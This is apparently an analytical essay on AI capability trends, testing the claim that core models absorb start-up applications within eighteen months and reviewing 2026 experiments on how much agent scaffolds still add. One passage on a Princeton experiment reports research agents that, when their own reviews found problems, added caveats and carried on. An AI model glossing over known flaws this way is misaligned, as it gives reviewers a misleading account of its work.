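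METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow the same trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. Kwa concedes that those two aren't fully independent, since both come from one fitted curve. The OpenAI data cast doubt on METR's expectation, because inside the company the 80% horizon seems to have barely moved while the 50% horizon more than doubled. If that pattern holds, Marcus's objection applies to the growth of horizons as well as their level, and is more serious than METR allows.

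### Freelance projects, software releases and research papers

Marcus also guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues introduced this test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). It gives agents real freelance projects that clients paid for and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Marcus may have been right about the model he had in mind, but his figure was a poor guide to frontier scores six months later.

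The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% multiplies the odds of success by 27. If the slope in METR's formula is 1, the odds are proportional to the time horizon, so the horizon would have doubled roughly every 2.7 months. With a score of 21%, it would have doubled every three to four months. The calculation is crude because the projects vary in length and kind, but it shows no sign that progress on them has been slower than on METR's tasks.

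The freelance results are the strongest evidence against a gap in growth between benchmarks and real work, because the work is varied and people judge its quality. But like METR's tasks, freelance projects have to be explained to an outsider, so they test little of the inside knowledge that a permanent employee uses. Even the best model still fails at most of the projects.

Evidence from finished software is less favourable. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. If output is coding raised to the power of its share of the work, as in Kwa's argument about Anthropic, these figures imply a share of about a quarter (2.8 to the power 0.25 is 1.3). Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code would then multiply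 output by about 1.7, less than the doubling Kwa inferred. The true share might be larger, since 180% is the top of the range, and releasing software is a different job from AI research.

A low share would not mean that the models are worse than their benchmark scores suggest, because a team with an excellent coding agent may still have to wait for someone to choose the features, review the changes and find customers. These delays limit the effects of AI even if the time horizon on real coding work is as long as METR's chart implies.

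Research is a harder case because much of the work is judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, describes an experiment with two unpublished papers. The researchers gave agents each paper's main questions, thousands of dollars of computing resources and six days. The original authors then reviewed the papers the agents wrote and rejected both.

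The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats to the text and carried on. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But more computing power alone would not have fixed these specific failures, since the agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

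### Whether testing in the world limits the pace

Narayanan offers a general explanation for why real work might lag behind benchmark gains. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation with Ajeya Cotra, he argues that agents can learn to handle unusual cases, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations. An agent that books travel, for example, has to encounter the failures that occur in real bookings. Collecting that experience takes time, and few customers want to bear the agent's mistakes while it learns.

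Cotra's main objection is that skills may transfer. Companies can train models on code, games and simulations and use them internally, all settings where data is plentiful. A model that learns there to pick up new tasks quickly may need little experience of booking travel to do it well. Narayanan agrees that this would count heavily against his view, but he sees the consequences of errors as a separate obstacle. He finds tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop, because a bad report wastes some of the user's time while a bad purchase costs money.

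Cotra also asks Narayanan whether he would change his mind if an agent could plan a wedding or do the shopping reliably, but too slowly and expensively to sell. He says that would be "super convincing", because he doesn't expect cost to be a barrier for long. At the time, he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power alone could make agents that reliable. The rise in the Remote Labor Index is partial evidence for Cotra, since models improved quickly on many kinds of paid work. But it falls short of the demonstration they described, because a score of 41% is far from reliable, and companies may have trained on similar projects.

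In the other test, Cotra imagines seeing AI companies' internal records and finding that they let AI systems lead teams, decide on purchases and move large sums. Narayanan says this would substantially change his views. Outsiders now have some of those records. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human work, but planning made up a minimal share of what they wrote, and people still set the research priorities. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex.

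Cotra and Narayanan are partly discussing different things. Narayanan expects the economy to change gradually over decades, because organisations adopt technology slowly and jobs shift towards whatever AI can't yet do. Cotra accepts that AI would take a long time to replace every job. She is concerned with where the first very large effects will appear, and thinks companies may apply AI almost entirely to building better AI. The limits Narayanan describes are weakest there, because an AI company can test agents on its own staff, needs no outside customer's permission and can discard most failed experiments without losing much.

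## The claim that applications are absorbed within eighteen months

Founders and investors often derive from forecasts of model progress a rule of thumb that core models absorb applications within about eighteen months. The rule has no known author. It circulates in podcasts, newsletters and advice to start-ups, and the period varies with the speaker.

### Who makes the claim

The eighteen-month figure appears in *A Blue Ocean Turns Red in <18 Months*, a September 2025 essay by Drew Breunig, who writes about building AI products. Breunig describes a four-stage cycle. A developer or researcher publishes a demo that attracts attention, open-source programmers build variants of it, a fast-moving company turns the idea into a product, and finally large companies add the same thing to their own products. Breunig writes that the cycle usually takes less than eighteen months.

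He counts at least eight such cycles and lists nine: turning plain-language questions into database queries (text-to-SQL), customer service bots, answering questions about documents, summarising meetings, search with written answers, code completion, coding agents, long research reports, and control of a web browser. He gives only one start date, 2022, for an early text-to-SQL system called CodexDB, so the eighteen months are an experienced observer's estimate rather than a measurement.

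Four months earlier, in *Will the Model Eat Your Stack?* (2025), Breunig had named a related quantity, the subsumption window, which is the time between a product's launch and when a newer model can replicate its core function unaided. His main example was the first wave of products built on GPT-3.5-generation models. Their makers spent months tuning prompts for one subject, and then GPT-4-level models did much of the same work from a single casual prompt. Breunig gave no typical length for the window, but he quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked what any company should bet on when the technology could be twice as good in a year.

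Sam Altman had made the point more bluntly in April 2024. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*, he told a podcast that 95% of start-ups should build for much better models than those of the day, though many had built for the existing ones. If GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, he said, OpenAI would steamroll any company that relied only on GPT-4's limits. OpenAI sells its models to these start-ups and competes with some of them, so Altman was not a neutral adviser. GPT-5 arrived 16 months after his warning but 29 months after GPT-4, so a company that launched alongside GPT-4 had much longer than eighteen months.

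Others expect the same outcome on a different schedule. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that the next generation of models will absorb almost all the code in today's scaffolds. In *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, the engineer Dan McAteer (2026) gives no timeframe but describes a loop in which models absorb what the scaffold does and engineers then delete that part of the scaffold.

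The investor Elad Gil gives a similar timeframe for when to sell a company. In *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, from April 2026, he advises most AI companies to consider selling themselves within 12 to 18 months. He cites the internet boom, when about 2,000 companies went public and only a dozen or two survived. TechCrunch's *The 12-month window* (2026) reports his view that most businesses spend about a year at their peak value. Competition between start-ups could make his advice right even if models absorbed no applications.

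### Three things people call absorption

Mathematics has a clear example of absorption into the core model, where training puts the ability into the model's weights. Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later it used a single language model with extended reasoning, as one of the hosts pointed out in Latent Space's February 2026 podcast *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*.

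When OpenAI added document uploads to ChatGPT, a model maker absorbed an application into its own product. Breunig's cycle also includes a third kind of absorption, in which another established company copies the application using a model it rents or builds. For example, the data platforms Tableau, Snowflake and Databricks copied text-to-SQL.

His eighteen-month cycle ends when large companies offer the feature, either in a model maker's product or in an incumbent's copy. The subsumption window ends when a model can do the job by itself, and he never said how long that takes. Applying eighteen months to core models therefore combines the number from one essay with the definition from the other. The usual claim is about core models and their makers, so it also excludes copies by companies such as Snowflake.

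A start-up can lose more when a core model absorbs its application than when another company adds the same feature to a product. Suppose a company charges lawyers to check contracts. If the next core model can do this from one prompt, any rival can offer the same service, and the price falls towards the cost of computing. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, predicts the same fall in price for AI agents generally. Lawyers are expensive because few people have the training, he argues, but once a model can do the work there are effectively unlimited lawyers. If a model maker only adds contract checking to its chatbot, the start-up can still sell to firms that use another maker's model. If a legal publisher copies the service, the start-up may lose only the publisher's existing customers.

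### How absorption happens

Core models absorb applications most directly through training on behaviour that applications have shown to be useful. McAteer gives OpenAI's coding models as an example. OpenAI trained codex-1, released in May 2025, by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, in the kind of software that users would run it in. It later trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to compact its own history, which scaffolds had previously done, so that it could continue across several context windows, the stretches of text a model can attend to at once. Once a model has such an ability, engineers can remove the instructions that substituted for it. McAteer cites Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who said that his team had recently deleted 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code.

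A company that sells access to its model can also see which uses are growing. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says on the Latent Space podcast that a model company will know what its customers are doing because they do it on the company's model. In 2023, Business Insider quoted a prediction that OpenAI and Google would plan their features around whichever applications succeeded.

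McGrew's account of OpenAI suggests that model makers often learn less from applications than this implies. OpenAI started a project to teach GPT-3 to program as soon as it saw the model's results in January 2020. Around the same time, its researchers concluded that models should eventually be able to operate a computer. Two people who worked on that idea later developed computer use at Anthropic and Operator at OpenAI. While training o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI wanted the model to use tools as it reasoned, but this took about another six months. In these cases the maker already planned to close the gap, and the application had customers only because training took time.

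Better models also need less correction, even if nobody trains them on a particular application. When Anthropic released Claude 4, the head of Lovable, a company that lets people build apps by describing them, reported that the new model fixed most of the product's model errors. Breunig notes that the same improvement was available to Lovable's competitors.

A simple calculation shows why this erodes a scaffold's value. If a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability

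P = pⁿ

McAteer uses this to explain why early autonomous agents failed, since an agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time. A scaffold that corrects half of all errors would raise per-step reliability from 95% to 97.5%, or from 99% to 99.5%.

| Model's reliability per step | Steps in the task | Success without the scaffold | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
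| 95% | 20 | 36% | 60% |
| 99% | 20 | 82% | 90% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 61% |

The scaffold adds 24 points for the weaker model and less than 9 for the stronger one on the same task. On a task five times as long, it again adds 24 points. So a better model can make an application unnecessary for its original work while a similar application remains useful for harder work. Experiments on coding and research tasks have produced mixed results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that a roughly 100-line scaffold nearly matched a far more elaborate one on Claude Opus 4.5. But Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found that the most capable Anthropic model gained most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

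Applications can be copied quickly because everyone can rent the same model. Breunig argues that in earlier generations of software, a start-up had time to prove that a market existed before large companies assembled teams to enter it. When the model provides most of what an application does, large companies have little reason to wait.

Model makers and incumbents also already have users. ChatPDF, which let people upload a document and ask questions about it, launched on 2 March 2023 (Product Hunt, *ChatPDF*, 2023). In *ChatPDF.com*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, its maker reported 300,000 chats in ten days. At the end of October, ChatGPT's paying users got the same function in the product they already used (*OpenAI Teaches ChatGPT to Read PDFs and Pick Tools Without Being Asked*, 2023). Gizmodo described a post by the founder of ChatOCR, another such tool, that showed a steep drop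 in usage after the update. Joel Liu, whose company Vidline charged $10 a month for a similar feature, told Business Insider that he had suspected a few months earlier that OpenAI would do this.

### Nine dated cases

The next table takes most of its cases from Breunig's list and adds dates. Each interval starts with an early public system that did the job, even if badly, and ends with a well-known release that offered the same function in a core model, a model maker's product or an incumbent's product.

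| Function | Early application | Absorbed by | Months | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents | ChatPDF, March 2023 | ChatGPT file uploads, October 2023 | 8 | Maker's product |
| Coding agents | Devin, March 2024 | Claude Code, February 2025 | 11 | Maker's product |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 | 12 | Core model |
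| Long research reports | Stanford's STORM, February 2024 | OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | 12 | Maker's product |
| Text-to-SQL | CodexDB, April 2022 | Databricks Assistant, July 2023 | 15 | Incumbent's copy |
| Search with written answers | Perplexity, December 2022 | Google's AI Overviews, May 2024 | 17 | Maker's product |
| Marketing copy | Jasper, early 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 22 | Maker's product |
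| Browser control | Adept's ACT-1 demo, September 2022 | Claude's computer use, October 2024 | 25 | Core model |
| Alternating reasoning with tool use | ReAct prompts, October 2022 | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 30 | Core model |

The median time to absorption in the nine cases is 15 months, and the range is 8 to 30. The middle five took between 12 and 22 months. Eighteen months is a reasonable typical figure, perhaps slightly long, but a poor deadline, because three of the nine cases missed it.

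Makers' products and incumbents' copies took a median of 13 to 14 months, while the three core-model cases took 12, 25 and 30 months. Three cases are too few to establish a difference, but one would make sense. A company can add a document upload button using the model it already has, whereas browser control had to wait until models could interpret screenshots well enough. The olympiad case went faster partly because Google DeepMind owned both the specialised systems and the general model.

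Absorption may also be getting quicker. In the table, the five applications that appeared before 2023 took a median of 22 months, and the four since then took between 8 and 12. Faster model progress would produce this. An application whose advantage is equivalent to a sixfold longer time horizon would last eighteen months if models doubled their horizon every seven months, but only a little over nine months at METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. If absorption depended only on model capability, the eighteen-month rule would therefore hold at only one growth rate.

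But the method of collecting cases would also produce this pattern. An application from early 2024 can't have taken 40 months to be absorbed, because 40 months haven't passed. Suppose that half of all applications are absorbed after one year and the other half after three. Among those launched in the past two years, every absorbed one would have lasted a year. Slow cases from 2024 will join the list later, if at all.

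### How much the dates depend on judgement

The date of absorption is least certain for search with written answers. Microsoft previewed a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, two months after Perplexity launched. OpenAI released ChatGPT search in October 2024, 22 months after Perplexity's launch. Google's AI Overviews came between the two. Any of the three could reasonably count as the date of absorption, and the choice determines whether the case supports or contradicts the eighteen-month rule.

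Coding agents have the same problem at the start. AutoGPT, an open-source program that let a model pursue a goal in a loop, appeared in spring 2023, almost two years before Claude Code. McAteer calls it premature, because models then made too many mistakes for a loop to help. Devin came a year later, but McAteer cites a test by the research group Answer.AI in which its first version succeeded on only about 15% of tasks. He regards Claude Code as the first product to give a model autonomy at the right time. By that standard, the first coding agent that worked came from a model maker, so there was no outside application to absorb.

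Even for ChatPDF, the case with the clearest dates, it is unclear what counts as "working". In one of the first replies to its launch post, a commenter complained that its answers were deceptive and that changing the prompt helped only sometimes. A forecaster who starts counting when an application becomes reliable will measure a shorter time to absorption than one who starts from the demo.

The end date can also mean when the function becomes available elsewhere or when customers leave, and the two dates can be far apart. TechRadar's *When the model takes away the moat* reports that revenue at Jasper, which sold AI-written marketing copy, fell from about $120 million in 2023 to about $55 million in 2024. ChatGPT had been available since November 2022, so the largest recorded fall came more than a year after the absorption in the table. Jasper survived by selling tools for large companies'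 workflows and brand styles.

Sometimes the large company pays for the product's technology instead of copying it. Beckett (2026) points out that Google paid $2.4 billion to license the code of Windsurf, an AI code editor, and hire its founders, then launched its own editor, Antigravity, four months later. This looks like very rapid copying if measured from the date of the deal, but Windsurf was already on the market by then.

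### Why the list favours absorbed applications

People remember the applications that ChatGPT absorbed. Gizmodo collected reactions to the October 2023 update, including a tweet from the founder of an AI incubator that many start-ups had "just died", but doubted that the update would kill any. A list made from such reactions will leave out products that kept their customers.

*Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow* (Beliūnas, 2026) names four of the fastest-growing AI companies in November 2026. Harvey makes software for lawyers, OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions, Sierra sells customer service agents, and Basis automates accounting. All four began before 2025, so each has lasted longer than 22 months. Adding them to the nine cases raises the median from 15 months to 22, and the share absorbed within eighteen months falls from two-thirds to just under half. This calculation mixes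 companies with functions, and adding more of either can change the median, so the median means little until someone decides which applications belong in the sample.

Sierra sells customer service bots, which Breunig lists among the product types that large companies copied within eighteen months, yet it is growing quickly. The best supplier of a function may still be needed after the function becomes widely available. Perplexity also kept growing after Google and OpenAI entered its market, and in 2025 Breunig named it and the coding tool Cursor as rare companies that had grown fast enough to hold off larger ones.

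Statistics on failed companies have a related gap. The TechRadar column, by the head of a company that promotes wider ownership of AI models, reports that 81% of the AI start-ups that closed in the US in 2025 were "wrappers and apps", meaning products built mainly on someone else's model. Judging their risk of closing also requires knowing their share of all AI start-ups. If they made up 60% of the total, they closed at almost three times the rate of the others, but if they made up 90%, they closed at about half the rate.

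Some omissions have the opposite effect and make absorption look slower or rarer than it is. An idea that a model maker copies within weeks may never become well known enough to be remembered as an application, and a function that appears first in ChatGPT is never counted as a case. A proper test would choose a set of applications at launch, define absorption in advance, and follow every one of them. Without such a test, the evidence supports a typical period of one to two years for the prominent cases, but not an estimate of how many applications avoid absorption.

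### Which products last

Breunig thinks narrow products last. By September 2025, he writes, most of the general-purpose document tools from 2023 had changed direction or failed, while those that specialised in law, medicine, insurance or finance were thriving. Google or OpenAI could copy such a product, but adapting it to one profession and winning over that profession's customers would not be worth their while. In his earlier essay he also named the user interface and data as the parts of an application that best resist absorption.

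McGrew agrees about large organisations but gives a different reason. He says AI labs approach a business problem by asking how to train a model to solve it, and a single company's way of processing insurance claims is too small a problem to justify training a model. Often nobody at the company can fully describe the process, because the staff don't follow a single procedure. A start-up can build one general method for drawing out this knowledge, passing it to a model and turning the answers into decisions, and then use it at many companies. McGrew's examples are Palantir, where he used to work, and Distyl, in which he is an investor.

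McGrew disagrees with the common view, which Breunig partly shares, that a company's private data will protect it. A few years ago, financial firms trained their own models on private data, and McGrew says the next general GPT model beat all of them. He argues that much private data records work that people once did, such as telephoning customers or working through case studies. AI can now redo that work cheaply, so competitors can rebuild the data. He makes an exception for information about a particular customer that the customer trusts a company to use on their behalf. For example, knowing a client's investments lets a financial adviser give that client better advice, though it doesn't make the adviser more skilled. A better model can't supply this information.

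Eric Olson (2024), in *Sam Altman warned OpenAI will 'steamroll' AI startups*, defends the smaller companies on other grounds. He runs Consensus, a search tool for scientific papers, and argues that most software companies begin as a thin layer over someone else's technology, as Salesforce did with an Oracle database. He adds that Consensus can use whatever a new model can do. He also compares Google's AI Overviews with Perplexity and attributes Perplexity's greater popularity to details such as speed and a simple screen. The Salesforce comparison is limited, because a better model might become able to manage a sales team by itself, which a better database would not.

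Events in 2026 have weakened part of this case. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had introduced tools for specific industries that compete with companies building on its models. According to Beliūnas, the leading AI companies now also send their engineers to work inside large corporations and sell connections to popular business software, work that McGrew had assumed they would leave to others. A narrow focus alone protects a product less than it did in 2025, though the growth of Harvey and OpenEvidence suggests that it still helps.

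Several people suggest testing whether a product improves when the model does. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said companies that keep asking for early access to the next model are probably on the right track. Beliūnas reports that the four fast-growing companies get stronger with each release, but according to the same article's subtitle, OpenAI and Anthropic will absorb every product that gets better when their models do. The test doesn't distinguish these companies from Jasper, whose writing also improved with every OpenAI model but whose customers could get the improvement directly from OpenAI. It is more useful to ask what customers would still lack if they had only the new model. For a hospital or law firm, the answer might include access to records, a contract that assigns responsibility for mistakes, and someone to set the system up.

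Casado considers a future in which even these advantages are not enough, because model companies have more money. If Anthropic can raise three times as much in each funding round as in the one before, it might raise more than all the companies that build on its models put together, and it could enter each of their markets in turn. In the past, a software company with that much money would still have had to wait for its engineers to build the products. A model company can spend the money on training and have a better model within a year, with a team of perhaps 10 or 20 people. On this view, a lab could take over the applications built on its models without any breakthrough in general intelligence.

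Casado calls this outcome an open question and describes an opposite future in which competing models quickly catch up with one another and software splits into many more products. He also suspects that the model companies can keep expanding only while investors keep funding them. Their latest models earn back their training costs, but the companies spend more on the next ones than they make in profit.

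His colleague Sarah Wang thinks that some tasks may reach a point where a better model makes little difference. Customers would then pay for installation, support and everything else that makes the model useful, which an independent company could supply. Casado replies that few tasks may be narrow enough for this. When he writes software, he also asks the model about regulations, recent news and history, so he benefits from the most capable general model. He adds that several companies tried to build models only for coding and, as far as he can see, none worked.

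Gil's essay suggests a practical limit on how much a rich lab can take over. He expects shortages of memory chips to restrict computing power for at least two years, a constraint that money could not quickly remove. Every leading lab would then have to choose between training models, running them for customers and building applications. McGrew named coding as a market that all the leading labs were already eager to enter, but applications for smaller professions may be safe for as long as computing power earns more elsewhere.

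## Experiments on how far better models replace the software around them

Product histories can't show how much of an application's decline comes from better models, because the model makers also copied features and already had the customers. In 2026, several research groups tested this more directly by running the same model with different scaffolds. If better models make scaffolds unnecessary, an elaborate scaffold should help a strong model less than a weak one.

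### One agent session against four elaborate scaffolds

In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), researchers at EPFL and Apple, studied agents that build machine-learning systems. Earlier scaffolds for these agents ran the programs the model wrote, recorded attempts and chose what to try next. Developers then added search procedures, memory systems and teams of specialised agents. The researchers studied how much of this software still helps when the model can run commands itself.

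The main test used 30 tasks from MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. Each run had 24 hours on the same hardware, including one A100 graphics processor. The medal rate is the share of runs in which the agent's chosen solution would have won a medal against the human competitors.

The researchers began with a very simple setup and added one feature at a time, mostly using GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. At first the model received a description of the task and replied with a complete program, and the software sent back any error messages. They then let the model read and write files and run commands, which produced the largest gain in the study. Even the weaker Gemma 4 31B improved.

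Further features added little. The researchers tried four rules for choosing which earlier attempt to build on, such as always taking the latest or the best-scoring one. The largest gap between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. They then dropped the rules and let the model work in one continuous session for the full 24 hours, prompting it to continue whenever it stopped. This agent, called Malena, had a medal rate of 59%, about 7 to 12 percentage points higher than the versions with rules.

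Adding agents didn't help. On 14 tasks of intermediate difficulty, Malena's medal rate was 56%. It was 45% when the researchers encouraged the agent to delegate to subagents, 52% with three agents working in parallel, and 33% when those three could also send each other messages. Only the drop to 33% was clearly larger than chance variation.

Malena is minimal but still has a scaffold, which includes tools for running jobs in the background and checking the remaining time and hardware load. Without these tools, the medal rate fell from 59% to 51%.

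Finally, the researchers compared Malena with four published systems. The table gives medal rates in per cent, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0 (55.6 to 64.4) | 60.0 (56.7 to 63.3) | 52.2 (46.7 to 57.8) | 50.0 (46.7 to 54.4) | Not reported |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5 (58.3 to 66.7) | 45.8 (41.7 to 50.0) | 47.1 (42.3 to 52.2) | 39.2 (35.0 to 42.5) | 24.4 (18.9 to 30.0) |
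| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4 (37.8 to 51.1) | 50.0 (45.6 to 54.4) | 45.6 (40.0 to 51.1) | 26.7 (21.1 to 32.2) | 34.4 (28.9 to 40.0) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8 (14.4 to 21.1) | Not reported | 20.0 (15.6 to 24.4) | 22.2 (17.8 to 26.7) | Not reported |

With GLM 5.2, Malena clearly beat all four. With Kimi K3, Malena tied with Arbor on medals and ranked higher on the leaderboards. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor won more medals, but the interval for the difference ran from 13 points in Arbor's favour to 2 in Malena's, so Arbor's lead could be due to chance. None of the elaborate systems was reliably better than the single session on these three models.

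The results were different for Gemma, the weakest model. Its medal rates were too close to separate, but it placed 10.5 percentile points higher with MLEvolve than with Malena, a difference well outside the range of chance. GLM 5.2, a strong model, placed 15.4 points lower with MLEvolve than with Malena.

Kaggle solutions are public, so models might have memorised some. The researchers compared Malena's code with 1,350 real solutions and found no sign of copying. They also ran NatureBench, which gives an agent eight hours to beat a result published in a Nature-family journal. Over 40 tasks with GLM 5.2, Malena succeeded 22% of the time, AiScientist 18% and MLEvolve 11%. With Kimi K3, the rates were 27%, 27% and 12%. The score counts an agent's best attempt, and MLEvolve submitted about half as many attempts as the others, so the test may understate MLEvolve's ability.

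The main reason for caution is that the researchers built Malena and may have tuned it better than its rivals, although they did fix bugs in the other systems and try alternative settings. On ten tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, MLEvolve won no medals when the model reasoned at maximum effort but had a medal rate of 25% at medium effort, because shorter reasoning left time for more than three times as many attempts. The main comparison uses the better setting. With only three or four runs per task, the finding that Malena is no worse than the others on strong models is better supported than any estimate of how much better it is.

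Malena also costs more to run than some of its rivals. With GLM 5.2, model use cost $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for AiScientist, because Malena's single long session sends its whole history back to the model at every turn. The difference matters little here, since renting the graphics processor for a day costs $24 to $85, but it would matter more for office work that needs no special hardware.

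### What training has replaced

The researchers' proposed explanation, headed "Post-training ate the harness", is that training inside coding tools teaches the model to do what scaffolds used to do for it, such as recovering from a failed step or judging when a result is good enough. Much of post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from text, now takes place inside these tools, where the model earns rewards for planning, running and repairing programs over many steps.

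Their evidence comes from the DeepSeek V4 models. The preview versions gained almost nothing from access to files and commands. The final versions, which had comparable base models but much more training with coding tools, clearly benefited from that access. This evidence is limited to one family of models, and the researchers present the idea as a subject for future work.

If they are right, post-training made part of the scaffold more valuable. The final DeepSeek models benefited more than the previews from software that let them act on a computer. The strong models no longer needed software that made decisions for them. Better models are therefore more likely to replace an application that mainly tells the model what to do next than one that gives it access to something.

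An engineer at Anthropic described removing parts of a scaffold as newer models came out. The scaffold was meant to let Claude write whole applications without human help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it thought it was near its memory limit, so the scaffold regularly cleared the conversation and started a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't stop early, so the engineer removed the resets. The scaffold still split the work into sprints, each covering one feature. The engineer removed the sprints too when Opus 4.6 arrived, about three months after Opus 4.5.

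Two parts of the software around the model stayed. A planner turned a one-sentence request into a detailed specification, and without it the model built applications with fewer features. An evaluator clicked through the finished application looking for bugs. With Opus 4.6, running the evaluator was a waste of money on tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still caught real problems on harder ones.

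In a test with Opus 4.5, an engineer asked for a program for making simple video games. The run with the full scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent's, but it produced a game that the engineer could play. In the single agent's version, the characters didn't respond to input. This is one engineer's judgement of a few applications, but it suggests that particular parts of a scaffold can become obsolete within months.

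### Newer scaffolds with the same model

Scaffold developers could also stay ahead by improving their scaffolds. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada (2026) tested whether they do. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same Qwen model on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each release attempted every task twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

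The agent fixed 30.5% of the bugs on average, with no significant trend from the first release to the last. One of the earliest releases did best, at 39%, and one in the middle did worst, at 23%. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which customers pay for) used per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. The instructions sent at the start of each task grew by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which sent the whole conversation again.

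The two runs of a task gave the same result 87.7% of the time, which implies that chance would typically move a release's score by about 2.5 points. The best and worst releases were 16 points apart, so some updates probably changed how well the agent worked, but overall they didn't improve it. The study tested one scaffold with one model and stopped every run after ten minutes, which may have penalised slower releases. Later releases may also have suited newer Qwen models better than the one tested.

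Anthropic and OpenAI put far more work into their coding products than most application companies can, and they can train their models to work well in those products. In February 2026, METR tested whether this gives models longer time horizons in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex than in METR's own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the simpler of the two, the model takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, one agent gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals before the best one is carried out.

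METR found no significant difference in time horizon between Claude Code and ReAct, or between Codex and Triframe. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. METR suspected that Claude Code was running out of tokens, but allowing it four times as many barely changed the result.

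Part of the reason may be that people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. METR also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for coding, though it doubts that GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon. METR's measurements are too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either product, but they make it unlikely that a well-funded commercial scaffold multiplies the time horizon several times over.

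### Large differences in cost

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion. They analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on eight benchmarks, usually with both a general scaffold and one built for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the cost. The largest differences were on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers.

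They also measured how much scaffolds and models each explain. Cost and benchmark together accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. This comparison probably favours scaffolds, because better models usually cost more and the analysis therefore attributes some of their effect to cost. Most scaffolds were also used on just one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the effects of scaffold and benchmark, although the method tries to correct for that.

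Much of the disagreement with Brilliantov and colleagues comes from the difference in baselines. The leaderboard's general scaffold makes the model write Python for every action, even to search the web. Gundlach and colleagues stress that their results are relative to this scaffold and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. Malena and METR's ReAct are stronger baselines for coding because they let the model run commands directly, so other software has less to add.

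A small difference in accuracy between scaffolds can also correspond to a large difference in cost. If spending ten times as much on a task raises accuracy by four points, a scaffold that is eight points more accurate at the same cost can match its rival's accuracy for a hundredth of the money. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found a similar pattern when they ran two models with three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

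Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important. They speculate that a company such as Anthropic can train its models inside its own scaffold and gain an advantage that outsiders can't copy, and they cite the very high scores of Claude models in Claude Code on CORE-Bench. METR found no such advantage on its own tasks, so if the effect exists, it may be limited to certain kinds of work.

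### Unfamiliar tasks and weaker models

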